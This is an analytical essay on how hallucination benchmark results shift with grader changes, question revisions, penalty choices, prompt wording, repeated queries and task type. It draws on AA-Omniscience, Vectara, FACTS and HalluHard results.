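On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced AA-Omniscience's grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the benchmark's third grader in nine months. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had replaced the original grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, earlier in the year because Google was retiring the older model. A benchmark that uses a company's model as its grader has to switch when the company retires that model.

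The change could have affected scores because the original grading instructions are somewhat ambiguous. They require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, but one example accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 meters, on the grounds that the question already specifies the unit. Two graders could therefore mark the same answer differently, depending on whether they follow the rule or the example.

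A small difference in grading also changes the hallucination rate more for accurate models, because the rate's denominator shrinks as a model gets more questions right. If a stricter grader moved 1% of all questions from "partially correct" to "incorrect", every model's Net Score would fall by one point, but Argon's hallucination rate would rise by 1.9 points, Fable 5.1's by 3.2 and Fable 5.2's by almost 5. Hallucination rates will therefore become more sensitive to the grader as models improve.

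Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the effect was small. Most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, and the same models stayed at the top. Muse Spark 1.2 had the largest increase, 2.7 points. But these figures combine the changes to AA-Omniscience with changes to three other tests. HLE and AA-LCR got the same new grader, and a banking test got new task versions and an improved grading process.

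The Intelligence Index also barely reflects changes in hallucination. Under that summer's weights, 1 minus the hallucination rate made up 4% of the index, so if nothing else changed, a model's hallucination rate would have had to move by 25 points to shift the index by one. The reported stability is therefore good evidence about the overall ranking, but it doesn't show how much hallucination rates changed.

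Sixteen older models allow a more direct comparison because they appear both on the March board and in a secondary compilation of October's results for the original questions. Their hallucination rates changed by between −0.6 and +2.3 points, and only one of the 120 pairs of models swapped order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.98. Judges of summaries and of TruthfulQA answers differed far more. A likely reason for the smaller difference here is that the reference answers are short, so the grader mostly has to decide whether two names, dates or numbers match.

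This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the August change either. Artificial Analysis may have re-run some models between March and October, and the earlier change of grader may also fall within that period. The 16 models had all come out by March, and newer models might have moved more.

Net Scores in the spring and autumn tell a similar story:

| Model | Spring 2026 | October 2026, original questions |
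|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 31.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 20.5 |

The order stayed the same, but Gemini's lead over Opus shrank from about 7 points in the spring, on Jackson and colleagues' board, to 4.6 in October, in the compilation. A Google grader that slightly favoured Google's own models could explain the larger lead, but so could a fresh run or a few corrected questions.

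Some scores had changed before August. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort were both 39% accurate at launch and about 41% accurate in March, on what was nominally the same test. Their hallucination rates barely changed, from 64% to 64.2% for Grok 4 and from 81% to 82.1% for GPT-5. A more lenient grader would explain the rise in accuracy, but according to the version history, the grader first changed sometime between January and June, which may have been after the March scores.

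Artificial Analysis chose GPT-5.6 Luna for its strong agreement with human judgment, and its methodology page names HLE and AA-LCR as the tests behind that choice. Like AA-Omniscience, HLE has short-answer questions, so the result may well carry over to AA-Omniscience. But HLE's grader only has to decide whether an answer is right, while AA-Omniscience's must also distinguish wrong answers from partial answers and abstentions, and the hallucination rate depends directly on those distinctions.

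### The new questions in October

On October 27, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. It removed "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, and the 600 questions it had published for developers to try. It also added new questions and revised those that were ambiguous or contained errors. It must have removed at least 2,400 unpublished questions, and more if it added many new ones.

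The firm warns that scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. In the secondary compilation, Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15.1% to 4.3% and that of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 29.3% to 20.0%. Five models checked in both versions kept their order, so the ranking apparently changed much less than the rates did, although five models are too few to show how stable the rest of the ranking was.

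The ratio between the models' hallucination rates also changed. Argon's was about half of Grok 4.7's on the old questions and about a fifth on the new ones. A company advertising Argon could truthfully claim either figure, even if neither model had changed.

Removing easy questions can't by itself explain these falls. Suppose a model faces 6,000 questions, gets 3,600 right and 1,200 wrong, and abstains on the other 1,200. If the benchmark's maker then removes 2,000 questions that this model answered correctly, the results change as follows:

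| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Net Score | 40 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy and Net Score fall sharply, but the hallucination rate stays the same because its denominator excludes correct answers. According to the board's page, most models have lower Net Scores on version 1.1 for this reason.

Corrected questions are a more likely cause of the lower hallucination rates. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that knows the truth gets marked as hallucinating. This matters most for a cautious model, which makes few real mistakes. Suppose two models each fail to get 500 questions right, one with 75 wrong answers and the other with 350. On 50 of these questions, both models were actually right and the reference answer was wrong. Dropping those 50 has very different effects:

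| | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 75 of 500 (15.0%) | 25 of 450 (5.6%) |
| Bold model | 350 of 500 (70.0%) | 300 of 450 (66.7%) |

The cautious model's hallucination rate falls by almost two-thirds, while the bold one's hardly changes. The real figures look similar. Argon's rate fell by more than two-thirds, while Fable 5.1's September scores imply a rate of roughly 73%, close to its 70.0% in November.

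If this explanation is right, much of Argon's old hallucination rate came from errors in the benchmark. But Artificial Analysis's list of changes doesn't give the number of corrected questions, and Argon may have done better on the new questions. Rescoring each model's old answers on only the unchanged questions would separate the two explanations.

The top of the Net Score ranking also seems to have changed. In September, Jackson and colleagues' board had GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Fable 5.1 at 43. In the compilation's figures for version 1.1, Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 46.3 to 44.6. Both gaps are too small to show which model is better. On 3,000 questions, the difference between two Net Scores near these levels has a standard error of about two points if the models' errors are unrelated, and perhaps half that if they tend to fail on the same questions.

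Halving a test normally increases the margin of error in its scores by about 40%. The increase is probably smaller here for comparisons between leading models, because questions that they all answer correctly don't help tell them apart. Version 1.1 may therefore separate the best models about as well as its larger predecessor did.

### What the maker's stability checks cover

In one of two stability checks that Artificial Analysis has published, Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each on the original version and found that their Index scores had a standard deviation below 0.005. The Index runs from −100 to 100, and changing a single answer moves a model's score by at least 0.017 on that scale. The 0.005 therefore presumably refers to scores expressed as fractions, which makes it half a point on the Index.

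That suggests randomness in the models' answers has little effect on the results, which is why the firm runs each model only once. But all ten runs used the same questions, prompt and grader, so the standard deviation doesn't include any error those introduce.

The second check compares the questions in version 1.1 that the firm publishes with those it keeps private. Across 86 models, the correlation between public and private Net Scores was 0.991, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. Anyone who runs only the public questions should therefore get a fair idea of how a model compares with others.

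The correlation of 0.991 is high partly because the 86 models range so widely in ability, so it doesn't guarantee the order of the leading models. If the models' Net Scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, predicting one score from the other still leaves a typical error of about 3.3 points, and several of the best models could swap places within that margin.

The two sets may also be alike by design. For the original version, Jackson and colleagues sampled the public questions so that models would perform similarly on them and on the full set. If the firm built the new public set the same way, some of the agreement was guaranteed.

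The comparison also could not have detected developers training their models on the public questions, because the firm measured the correlation when it launched version 1.1. It had removed the 600 questions that were already public, and developers had not yet had time to train on the new ones. Repeating the comparison in a year would be more informative, because models that had learned the public answers would then score higher on the public set.

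Above all, the public and private sets share a grader, a prompt, a scoring rule and a method of writing questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour models from the GPT-5 family. Any such advantage would raise public and private scores equally, so it would not change the correlation between them.

The ranking changed when the questions were split by subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, while Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast was 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital choosing by the overall score would have picked Claude 4.1 Opus, although Grok 4 did better on health questions.

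### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Jackson and colleagues designed the Index in response to an argument by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most benchmarks report only accuracy, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An unsure model therefore loses nothing by guessing and may gain a point. Developers who train and select models to do well on such benchmarks will tend to get models that guess.

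Suppose a model is unsure about 1,000 questions, and its best guess on each has a 20% chance of being right. If it always guesses, it will get about 200 right and 800 wrong. On these questions, it would score about 20 points higher on accuracy than if it always abstained, but about 60 points lower on Net Score.

Two Google models on the March board show how much accuracy can hide. The answers of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at high effort, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, break down as follows:

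| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,354 | 3,315 |
| Wrong answers | 2,406 | 1,339 |
| Accuracy | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Hallucination rate | 90.9% | 49.9% |
| Net Score | 16 | 33 |

The newer model gave over 1,000 fewer wrong answers than its predecessor and only 39 fewer right ones. It is twice as good by Net Score but slightly worse by accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy might have rejected the change.

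This supports the claim that accuracy gives developers no reason to reduce guessing, but it doesn't show that accuracy benchmarks caused the guessing. Anthropic faced the same benchmarks as its competitors, yet its models had the three lowest hallucination rates when AA-Omniscience launched. Differences in its training methods or priorities presumably contributed. Scoring rules can be one cause of hallucination without being the main one, and changing them may do little if a developer doesn't use the new scores in training.

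### What a wrong answer should cost

One could object that any penalty for wrong answers is a value judgment. Net Score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a wrong answer counts against a model exactly as much as a right one counts for it. That may suit a quiz, but the harm from a wrong drug dose can far outweigh the time a right one saves. A writer collecting leads to check later may hardly mind a wrong answer.

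The size of the penalty also determines when a model should answer. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and the model has a probability $q$ of being right, answering gains $q$ and loses $k(1-q)$ on average. That is better than abstaining, which scores zero, only if

$$q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only when its confidence is above 50%, and with a penalty of 9, only when its confidence is above 90%. The table applies several penalties to the November results for Argon and Fable 5.1 and to the rounded December results for Fable 5.2 at max effort.

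| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more than | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% sure | 48.3 | 68.4 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 33% sure | 47.2 | 57.3 | 73 |
| 1 (Net Score) | 50% sure | 46.1 | 46.3 | 67 |
| 3 | 75% sure | 41.6 | 2.0 | 43 |
| 9 | 90% sure | 28.3 | −130.7 | −29 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 nearly tie because Artificial Analysis happened to choose a penalty for wrong answers almost exactly where their scores cross, at about 1.01. A slightly lower penalty would put Fable 5.1 clearly ahead, and doubling the penalty would put Argon ahead by about 20 points.

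Fable 5.2's lead depends much less on that choice. It stays ahead of Argon until the penalty for each wrong answer reaches about three points. A buyer choosing between those two models only needs to decide whether a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as a right one is good.

Rescoring old answers may be unfair to the models that abstain less, though. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than getting an answer wrong, but not how much better. If it stated a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 might abstain far more often and score well above −29. Testing this would require new answers, because those given under a mild instruction don't show how a model would respond to a stricter one.

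Jackson and colleagues had doubts about their penalty. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 at launch, ahead of all but three of the 36 real models. They noted, however, that every real model attempted at least 42% of the questions. They also suggested that a future version might use a penalty of 0.5, under which a model that answered everything and got half right would score 25 instead of 0. Version 1.1 kept the penalty at 1.

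The objection doesn't favour going back to accuracy, because a penalty of zero is a value judgment too, and a hard one to defend where errors do harm. It is a better argument against treating any single score as the ranking. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and hallucination rate separately, which is enough for readers to apply a penalty of their own:

$$\text{score} = 100\,\bigl(A - k\,H(1-A)\bigr)$$

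For example, a clinic that thinks a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right answer does good would score Argon at about 37 and Fable 5.2 at about 19. If the clinic passes unanswered questions to a search tool or a pharmacist, Argon's many abstentions may matter very little.

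## Changing the wording, or asking again

A hallucination rate can change even when the questions, the judge and the scoring rule stay the same. Rewording the tested model's prompt may change its answers, and rewording the judge's instructions may change the verdicts on the same answers. Repeating the test with no changes can also give a different result, because a model's word choice is partly random. Readers can rarely separate these effects on a leaderboard. Vectara, for example, reworded its prompt and replaced its documents at the same time.

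### The same score from different answers

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 models on eight benchmarks of factual knowledge, using 10 to 50 versions of each question. On several benchmarks, a model's overall accuracy stayed nearly the same from one version to the next, but its answers to individual questions changed. The researchers call this prompt multiplicity.

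They measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of a benchmark's questions on which at least two versions produce different answers. If $G(p_i(x_k))$ is the model's answer to version $i$ of question $k$, and there are $n$ questions, then

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{i,j}\;\mathbb{1}\left[G(p_i(x_k)) \neq G(p_j(x_k))\right]$$

where the last term is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Self-consistency applies to a single question. It is the probability that two versions chosen at random produce the same answer, and Ganesh and colleagues call a question prompt-sensitive if this is below 0.8.

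Ambiguity is a stricter measure than self-consistency. If 19 of 20 versions give the same answer and one gives a different answer, the question counts as ambiguous, but its self-consistency is about 0.9. An ambiguity of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the model answers half the questions at random.

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on 20 versions of Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, changing only the order of the options. They report that accuracy varied by less than 0.5% while models changed their answers to more than half of the questions. In their full results, both statements hold for only four of the models. Across all 16, the standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, and the share of questions whose answers changed (ambiguity) ranged from 31% to 70%.

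| Model on Med-HALT | Accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 0.42 | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 0.23 | 31.0% |
| Bloom 3B | 28.0% | 1.42 | 70.1% |

The average can stay almost the same because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Suppose a model always gets 1,000 of a test's 5,000 questions right and 1,000 wrong, and has a 25% chance of being right on each of the other 3,000. It will score about 35%. The number it gets right among those 3,000 has a standard deviation of √(3,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 24, which is about half a percentage point of the total score. The score looks as steady as Llama 2's, although the answers to 60% of the questions can change between right and wrong each time the test is run.

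Because reshuffling the options changes accuracy so little, a ranking by accuracy should mostly hold. Llama 3 8B had the highest accuracy on Med-HALT, 2.5 points above the next model, and reshuffling would normally shift either model's score by far less than that. The two chat models in the table are only 0.3 points apart, so they could easily swap places.

But Llama 2 changed its answers on about twice as many questions as Llama 3, a difference that accuracy scores also hide. A right answer that depends on the order of the options is partly luck. When Ganesh and colleagues counted only answers that were consistently right, scores of 25 to 30% on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT fell to between 15 and 20%. Ranking by consistently right answers would probably separate the two chat models.

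Averages weren't stable on every benchmark either. In FEVER, models judge whether claims are true, and the researchers varied the 16 worked examples before each question. Llama 3 8B averaged 57% with a standard deviation of 12 points, so the choice of examples could have put it almost anywhere in the ranking. Bloom 7.1B changed its verdict on fewer than 1% of the claims, but its accuracy was 50%, presumably because it gave nearly every claim the same verdict.

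All of this evidence comes from old, fairly small models. The newest is Llama 3, from 2024, and none has more than 30 billion parameters. The models also chose from fixed options, and most of the prompt variations reordered those options or changed the worked examples without rewording the question. The main exception is Wiki-FACTOR, for which a small model wrote ten paraphrases of each prompt. Models changed their answers on 37 to 48% of its questions, but the researchers didn't check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. A current chatbot writing free text could be much more consistent.

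When a model can search for documents, the wording of a question may also affect which documents it finds. In one Wiki-FACTOR question, Llama 3 8B Instruct usually chose the statement that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992, when the correct year was 1989. After the researchers added a search tool, some paraphrases retrieved a document with the right year and others didn't. The question's self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45 because an error that had been fairly constant now depended on the wording. Search reduced errors overall but made more of the remaining ones depend on the prompt.

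### Asking for short answers

Unlike reordering the options, some instructions change what a good answer looks like. Companies that build chatbots often tell the model to be brief, which saves time and computing costs. In 2025 the testing company Giskard found with its Phare benchmark that asking for short answers made some models up to 20% less resistant to hallucination. Giskard's explanation was that correcting a mistake in the question takes space. A model told to explain in one sentence why Napoleon was unusually short has little room to add that his height was about average for his time.

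The 20% applies to the worst case. An instruction that affects some models more than others can change their ranking as well as their rates, so a buyer would benefit from testing models with the instructions its own product will use.

The same instruction to be brief can help on other tasks. Vectara's length limit leaves less room for unsupported claims, and on AA-Omniscience a model can abstain in a few words.

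### Five wordings for one judge

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) kept the tested models' answers fixed and reworded the judge's instructions. Claude 3 Opus wrote four new versions of each existing judge prompt. For example, one prompt asks whether a reply is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". People compared the prompts in pairs and rated how well they matched in the task they asked for, giving an average score of 76 out of 100.

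The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for chance like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. When a judge used the same prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. When the wording changed, kappa averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table, though the text gives 0.24. Ten people who rated answers under the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

The drop was smaller for groundedness, which is close to what this field calls faithfulness. Judges checking answers against supplied evidence had an average kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.47 when they checked them against a reference answer. With Kimi K2.5 as the judge, rewording the groundedness prompt made almost no difference.

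Subasic and colleagues then tested rankings. A single judge model scored the answers of GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus under all five wordings.

| Task | Average Kendall's tau between wordings | Reported rate of rank changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat replies, DailyDialog | 1.00 | 0% |
| Chat replies, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 10% |
| Chat replies, Persona | 0.80 | 10% |
| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 | 40% |
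| Answer correctness, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 43.3% |

On SQuAD v2, which asks questions about short passages, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third depending on the wording, and Qwen anywhere from first to fourth. Four models make six pairs, so a tau of 0.18 means that about two and a half pairs were inverted on average, compared with three for two unrelated rankings.

This result is striking, but it rests on only 100 samples per task. Suppose a judge accepts 86 of one model's 100 answers and 84 of another's. The standard error of that two-point gap is about five points, so we can't tell which model is better. A new wording could reverse their order by changing only three verdicts. The researchers averaged their results over three sets of samples, which gives a better estimate of tau but doesn't make the order within each set more reliable.

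Some of the reshuffling might have happened even without rewording. In the five runs with an unchanged prompt, only 89.8% of the scores matched. The researchers measured this agreement for individual scores but not for rankings, so it is unclear how often the four models would have changed places with the same prompt.

The prompts aren't exactly equivalent either. The original correctness prompt gives a score of 2 for "major omissions or contradictions". One of the new versions mentions contradictions only under a score of 1. A judge that followed both prompts exactly could give the same answer different scores.

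The SQuAD result is therefore a good reason to distrust a ranking of four similar models based on 100 answers and one judge prompt. It is much weaker evidence about a leaderboard with thousands of questions and large gaps between models.

The results for chat replies support that reading. The prompt for those replies had an average kappa of 0.28, lower than the 0.47 for correctness, yet the models' order on DailyDialog never changed. Their scores may have been far enough apart to preserve the order, or a new wording may have raised or lowered them all together.

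Using several wordings seems to bring the scores closer to people's ratings. On three datasets, scores from the original prompts correlated with human ratings at 0.42 to 0.49. Averaging over all five wordings raised the correlation to 0.54 or 0.55. Keeping a score only if more than half of the prompts agreed on it gave the highest correlation, 0.63. But on tasks with graded scores, the prompts reached such agreement only 59% of the time. A benchmark that dropped the rest would lose many of its hardest cases, the same problem as with the unclear verdicts on TruthfulQA.

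### Twelve wordings and a steadier order

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found that changing the judge prompt greatly changed the rates of harmful answers but left the ranking of models fairly stable. The study is a larger test of judge prompts, but it is only indirect evidence about hallucination benchmarks because it measures harmful answers, not hallucinations. Six models responded to 400 requests from HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful or forbidden content, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response under 12 prompts.

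Half of the prompts told the judge to assess a response claim by claim, and the other half asked for a single overall verdict. Separately, half cast the judge as an expert. Zhang wrote three wordings of each combination and used the same definition of harm throughout. The ranks below run from the fewest harmful answers to the most and ignore ties.

| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Places |
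|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 3–4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3–5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 4–5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 6 |

DeepSeek's rate nearly tripled between the most lenient prompt and the strictest, a difference of 24.2 points, but it ranked last under every prompt. The average tau between prompts was 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The models that changed places were in the middle of the ranking and had similar rates.

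Most of the variation came from small differences in phrasing. The prompts that cast the judge as an expert called it a "senior AI safety evaluator" in one version and a "seasoned content safety specialist" in another. The second set of prompts led to stricter judgments with most models. Even among prompts with the same structure and style, DeepSeek's rate varied by up to 20.1 points.

A stricter prompt moves the judge's cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable answers, so it matters most where many answers are close to that line. The share of answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 points on requests involving copyright, where a paraphrase might or might not count as harmful, but didn't vary on harassment, where the judge found no harmful answers. Summaries with a lot of true but unsupported background would presumably be sensitive to the prompt, as the copyright requests were.

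Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which of the 12 rates is closest to the truth. In a separate test that spread the prompts over three judge models, tau fell to 0.74, but the drop could be due to the judges, the wording or both.

### Asking again

Some judges give nearly the same score when asked again. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), AI graders marked the same student work five times. The standard deviation for a given assignment was 0.05 marks for Claude, 0.01 for Gemini and 0.73 for GPT, whose marks crossed a grade boundary on about 13% of assignments. Repeatability also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. With the prompt unchanged, Subasic and colleagues found a kappa of 0.89 at a temperature near zero and 0.39 at 0.7.

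The tested models' answers also vary, and people who use public chatbots can't usually control the temperature. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, spent ten weeks in 2026 asking leading AI models the same questions every day. For its October report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity checked several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, some about simple facts and others about subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. One of the five criteria was consistency, meaning that a chatbot should give materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently.

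Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The checkers found a few clear inconsistencies, including one case in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Outdated information was more common, as were rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere.

A chatbot's answer may change from Sunday to Monday because of randomness, but also because the company updated the model, the chatbot found a different web page, or the facts changed. Errors can also persist after better information becomes available. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes an earlier trial in which models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. Full Fact (2026) found that models gave misinformation about such claims both before and after it published articles on them.

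Twenty-two questions are enough to find problems but not to rank chatbots precisely. Asking them every day for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot. If a tenth of those were wrong and each answer was independent, the standard error would be less than one percentage point. But if a chatbot gave the same answers every day, there would be only 22 independent results, and the standard error would be more than six points. The true figure lies somewhere between. Asking many questions about one passage creates the same problem.

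### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, measures inconsistency. It has 544 easy prompts, some with images, in 136 families of four. A model gets credit only if it is right every time, rather than for its average over attempts. The exam isn't a hallucination benchmark in the narrow sense, because it tests elementary tasks in general and many of the failures are in basic visual perception. But a hallucination benchmark could use the same scoring rule.

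The ranking depends heavily on how repeated attempts are scored. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the top 12 models all scored between 99.3% and 100% when one right answer in several attempts was enough. If the score counts families, 99.3% means missing one of the 136, so that rule hardly separates the models. When every attempt had to be right, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. The families include small changes in presentation, so these scores reflect sensitivity to wording as well as to chance.

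Small error rates add up quickly under such a rule. If a model has a 99% chance of being right on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of being right 100 times in a row is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To reach 99% over 100 attempts, it would need to be right about 99.99% of the time on each one.

Real errors aren't independent, because models fail repeatedly on some questions and hardly ever on others. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a question about a pregnant patient who needs treatment for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, however they ordered the options. But when they asked it how many lobes are needed to form a permanent tooth, its answer varied between one, two, three and four.

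Three invented models show why this matters for a ranking. Each answers 100 questions 100 times and is right 99% of the time overall.

| Model | Pattern of errors | Right at least once | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% chance of error on every question | 100% | 37% |
| B | 10% chance of error on ten questions, none on the rest | 100% | 90% |
| C | Always wrong on one question, always right on the rest | 99% | 99% |

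The three models have the same average accuracy, but Model C ranks last if one right answer is enough and first if every answer must be right. For a given average, A's pattern produces the lowest score under the stricter rule, that every answer must be right. A model with the same average would therefore score at least 37% under that rule if its chance of success varied from question to question but its repeated attempts at each question were independent.

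Users could catch many of A's mistakes by asking twice and comparing the answers, but C's mistake would look the same every time. Some automatic hallucination detectors can also miss mistakes that repeat. Ganesh and colleagues tested four methods that rely on signs of uncertainty and found that they were generally better at telling stable answers from unstable ones than right answers from wrong ones.

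The number of attempts can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose model D is always wrong on 10% of questions and always right on the others, so it makes ten times as many errors as A. With five attempts per question, A is right every time on about 95% of questions and D on 90%. D moves ahead at the eleventh attempt, and by 100 attempts A has fallen to 37% while D is still at 90%.

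## The same models on summaries, short questions and long conversations

In late 2026, two leaderboards ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in opposite order on hallucination. On Vectara's, GPT-6 Sol hallucinated in 6.5% of its summaries and Argon in 12.1%. On AA-Omniscience, where models answer questions from memory, GPT-6 Sol's hallucination rate was 60.8% and Argon's was 4.3%. These figures come from a secondary compilation of the leaderboards' results.

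Rewording a prompt or replacing a judge mostly reorders models with close scores. These two models are far apart on both boards, but which one scores higher depends on the task.

### Five benchmarks side by side

Three more benchmarks cover other kinds of task. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduced a set of 1,000 short factual questions. Models answer them without tools, and another model grades the answers. The questions are a corrected selection from OpenAI's larger SimpleQA set (2024), which had some wrong reference answers.

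*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) presents a Google benchmark in four parts. In Grounding, models answer from a long document, and a panel of judges grades the answers. Parametric consists of closed-book questions that reflect what many users want to know, have answers in Wikipedia and proved hard for models. In Search, models have a web search tool, and in Multimodal, they answer questions about images. The scores are accuracies, so higher is better.

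*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests long answers. The model must cite sources for its factual claims across three turns of a conversation, and a judge looks up the sources.

The table shows five models that appear on more than one of these boards. The FACTS scores come from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. A dash means there is no figure.

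| Board and date | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, new articles: hallucination rate, November 2025 to late 2026 | 15.1% | 13.6% | – | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| AA-Omniscience, original questions: hallucination rate, March 2026 | 82.1% | 90.9% | – | – | – |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1: hallucination rate, November 2026 | – | – | – | 60.8% | 4.3% |
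| FACTS Grounding: accuracy, December 2025 | 69.6% | 69.0% | 62.1% | – | – |
| FACTS Parametric: accuracy, December 2025 | 55.8% | 76.4% | 30.6% | – | – |
| HalluHard, no web search: hallucination rate, February 2026 | 64.8% | 61.9% | 60.0% | – | – |

GPT-5's hallucination rate is 15% on Vectara, 65% on HalluHard and 82% on AA-Omniscience, but these are shares of different things. Vectara's rate is a share of summaries, HalluHard's is a share of mostly individual claims, and AA-Omniscience's is a share of the questions the model didn't get right. Fan and colleagues reported a rate of about 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics.

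The models' order also changes. Claude Opus 4.5 is 25 points behind GPT-5 on FACTS Parametric but has the lowest hallucination rate of the three on HalluHard. Abstention may partly explain this, since Opus's 30.6% on FACTS Parametric doesn't separate wrong answers from declined questions.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on Google's board, with an average of 68.8% over the four parts. It also beat GPT-5 on accuracy, by about 56% to 41%, on AA-Omniscience, which Google doesn't run. This is some evidence against bias in Google's ranking. Gemini 3 Pro had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience because it guessed more often when it didn't know.

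### How far the rankings agree

The secondary compilation has enough data to calculate rank correlations for larger groups of models. Across 19 models, the rank correlation between Vectara's hallucination rates and those from AA-Omniscience's original questions is about −0.05. Across 12 models, the rank correlation between accuracy on SimpleQA Verified and accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 is about 0.75.

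Working backwards from the first figure shows how weak it is. If no models tie, a rho of −0.05 over 19 models means that the squared differences in rank add up to about 1,197:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 1197}{19\times 360} = -0.05$$

The typical shift is the square root of 1,197/19, or about eight places, which is about what shuffling the 19 models at random would produce. For the 12 models on the two question sets, the typical shift is between two and three places, about half of what shuffling would produce.

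Both correlations are imprecise, with rough 95% intervals of −0.5 to 0.4 for the first and 0.3 to 0.9 for the second. Vectara and AA-Omniscience may therefore agree a little or disagree quite a lot, but they are unlikely to rank the models in nearly the same order.

The two correlations may differ because of the task, the measure or both. The 0.75 correlation is between accuracy scores on SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, which share a type of task. The −0.05 correlation is between Vectara's and AA-Omniscience's hallucination rates, which have different denominators. Comparing Vectara's rates with AA-Omniscience's accuracy would help to separate the effect of the task from that of the measure.

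The models also aren't a random sample, because they are only the ones that both boards happened to test. A single name can cover different reasoning settings or builds. On Vectara's old board, changing only GPT-5's reasoning setting moved it about 80 places.

### Why GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon swap places

Vectara gives the model an article that contains everything it needs. To score well, the model has to leave out any other information from its training or its own inferences, and abstaining does little to raise its score.

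AA-Omniscience gives the model only the question. To get a low hallucination rate, the model has to detect when it lacks the knowledge to answer and say that it can't.

A model can be good at short questions and poor at summaries, or the reverse. For example, it might admit that it doesn't know the heating value of a fuel, yet add a plausible inference when it summarizes a technical manual. Its caution about missing facts may not help with the summary, because the manual contains all the facts it needs.

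Sampling error can't explain the reversal. The gap on Vectara's 7,700 articles is 5.6 points, about 12 times its standard error, and the gap on AA-Omniscience is ten times as wide. New questions can't explain it either, since Argon's rate on the original AA-Omniscience questions was 15.1%, also far below 60.8%.

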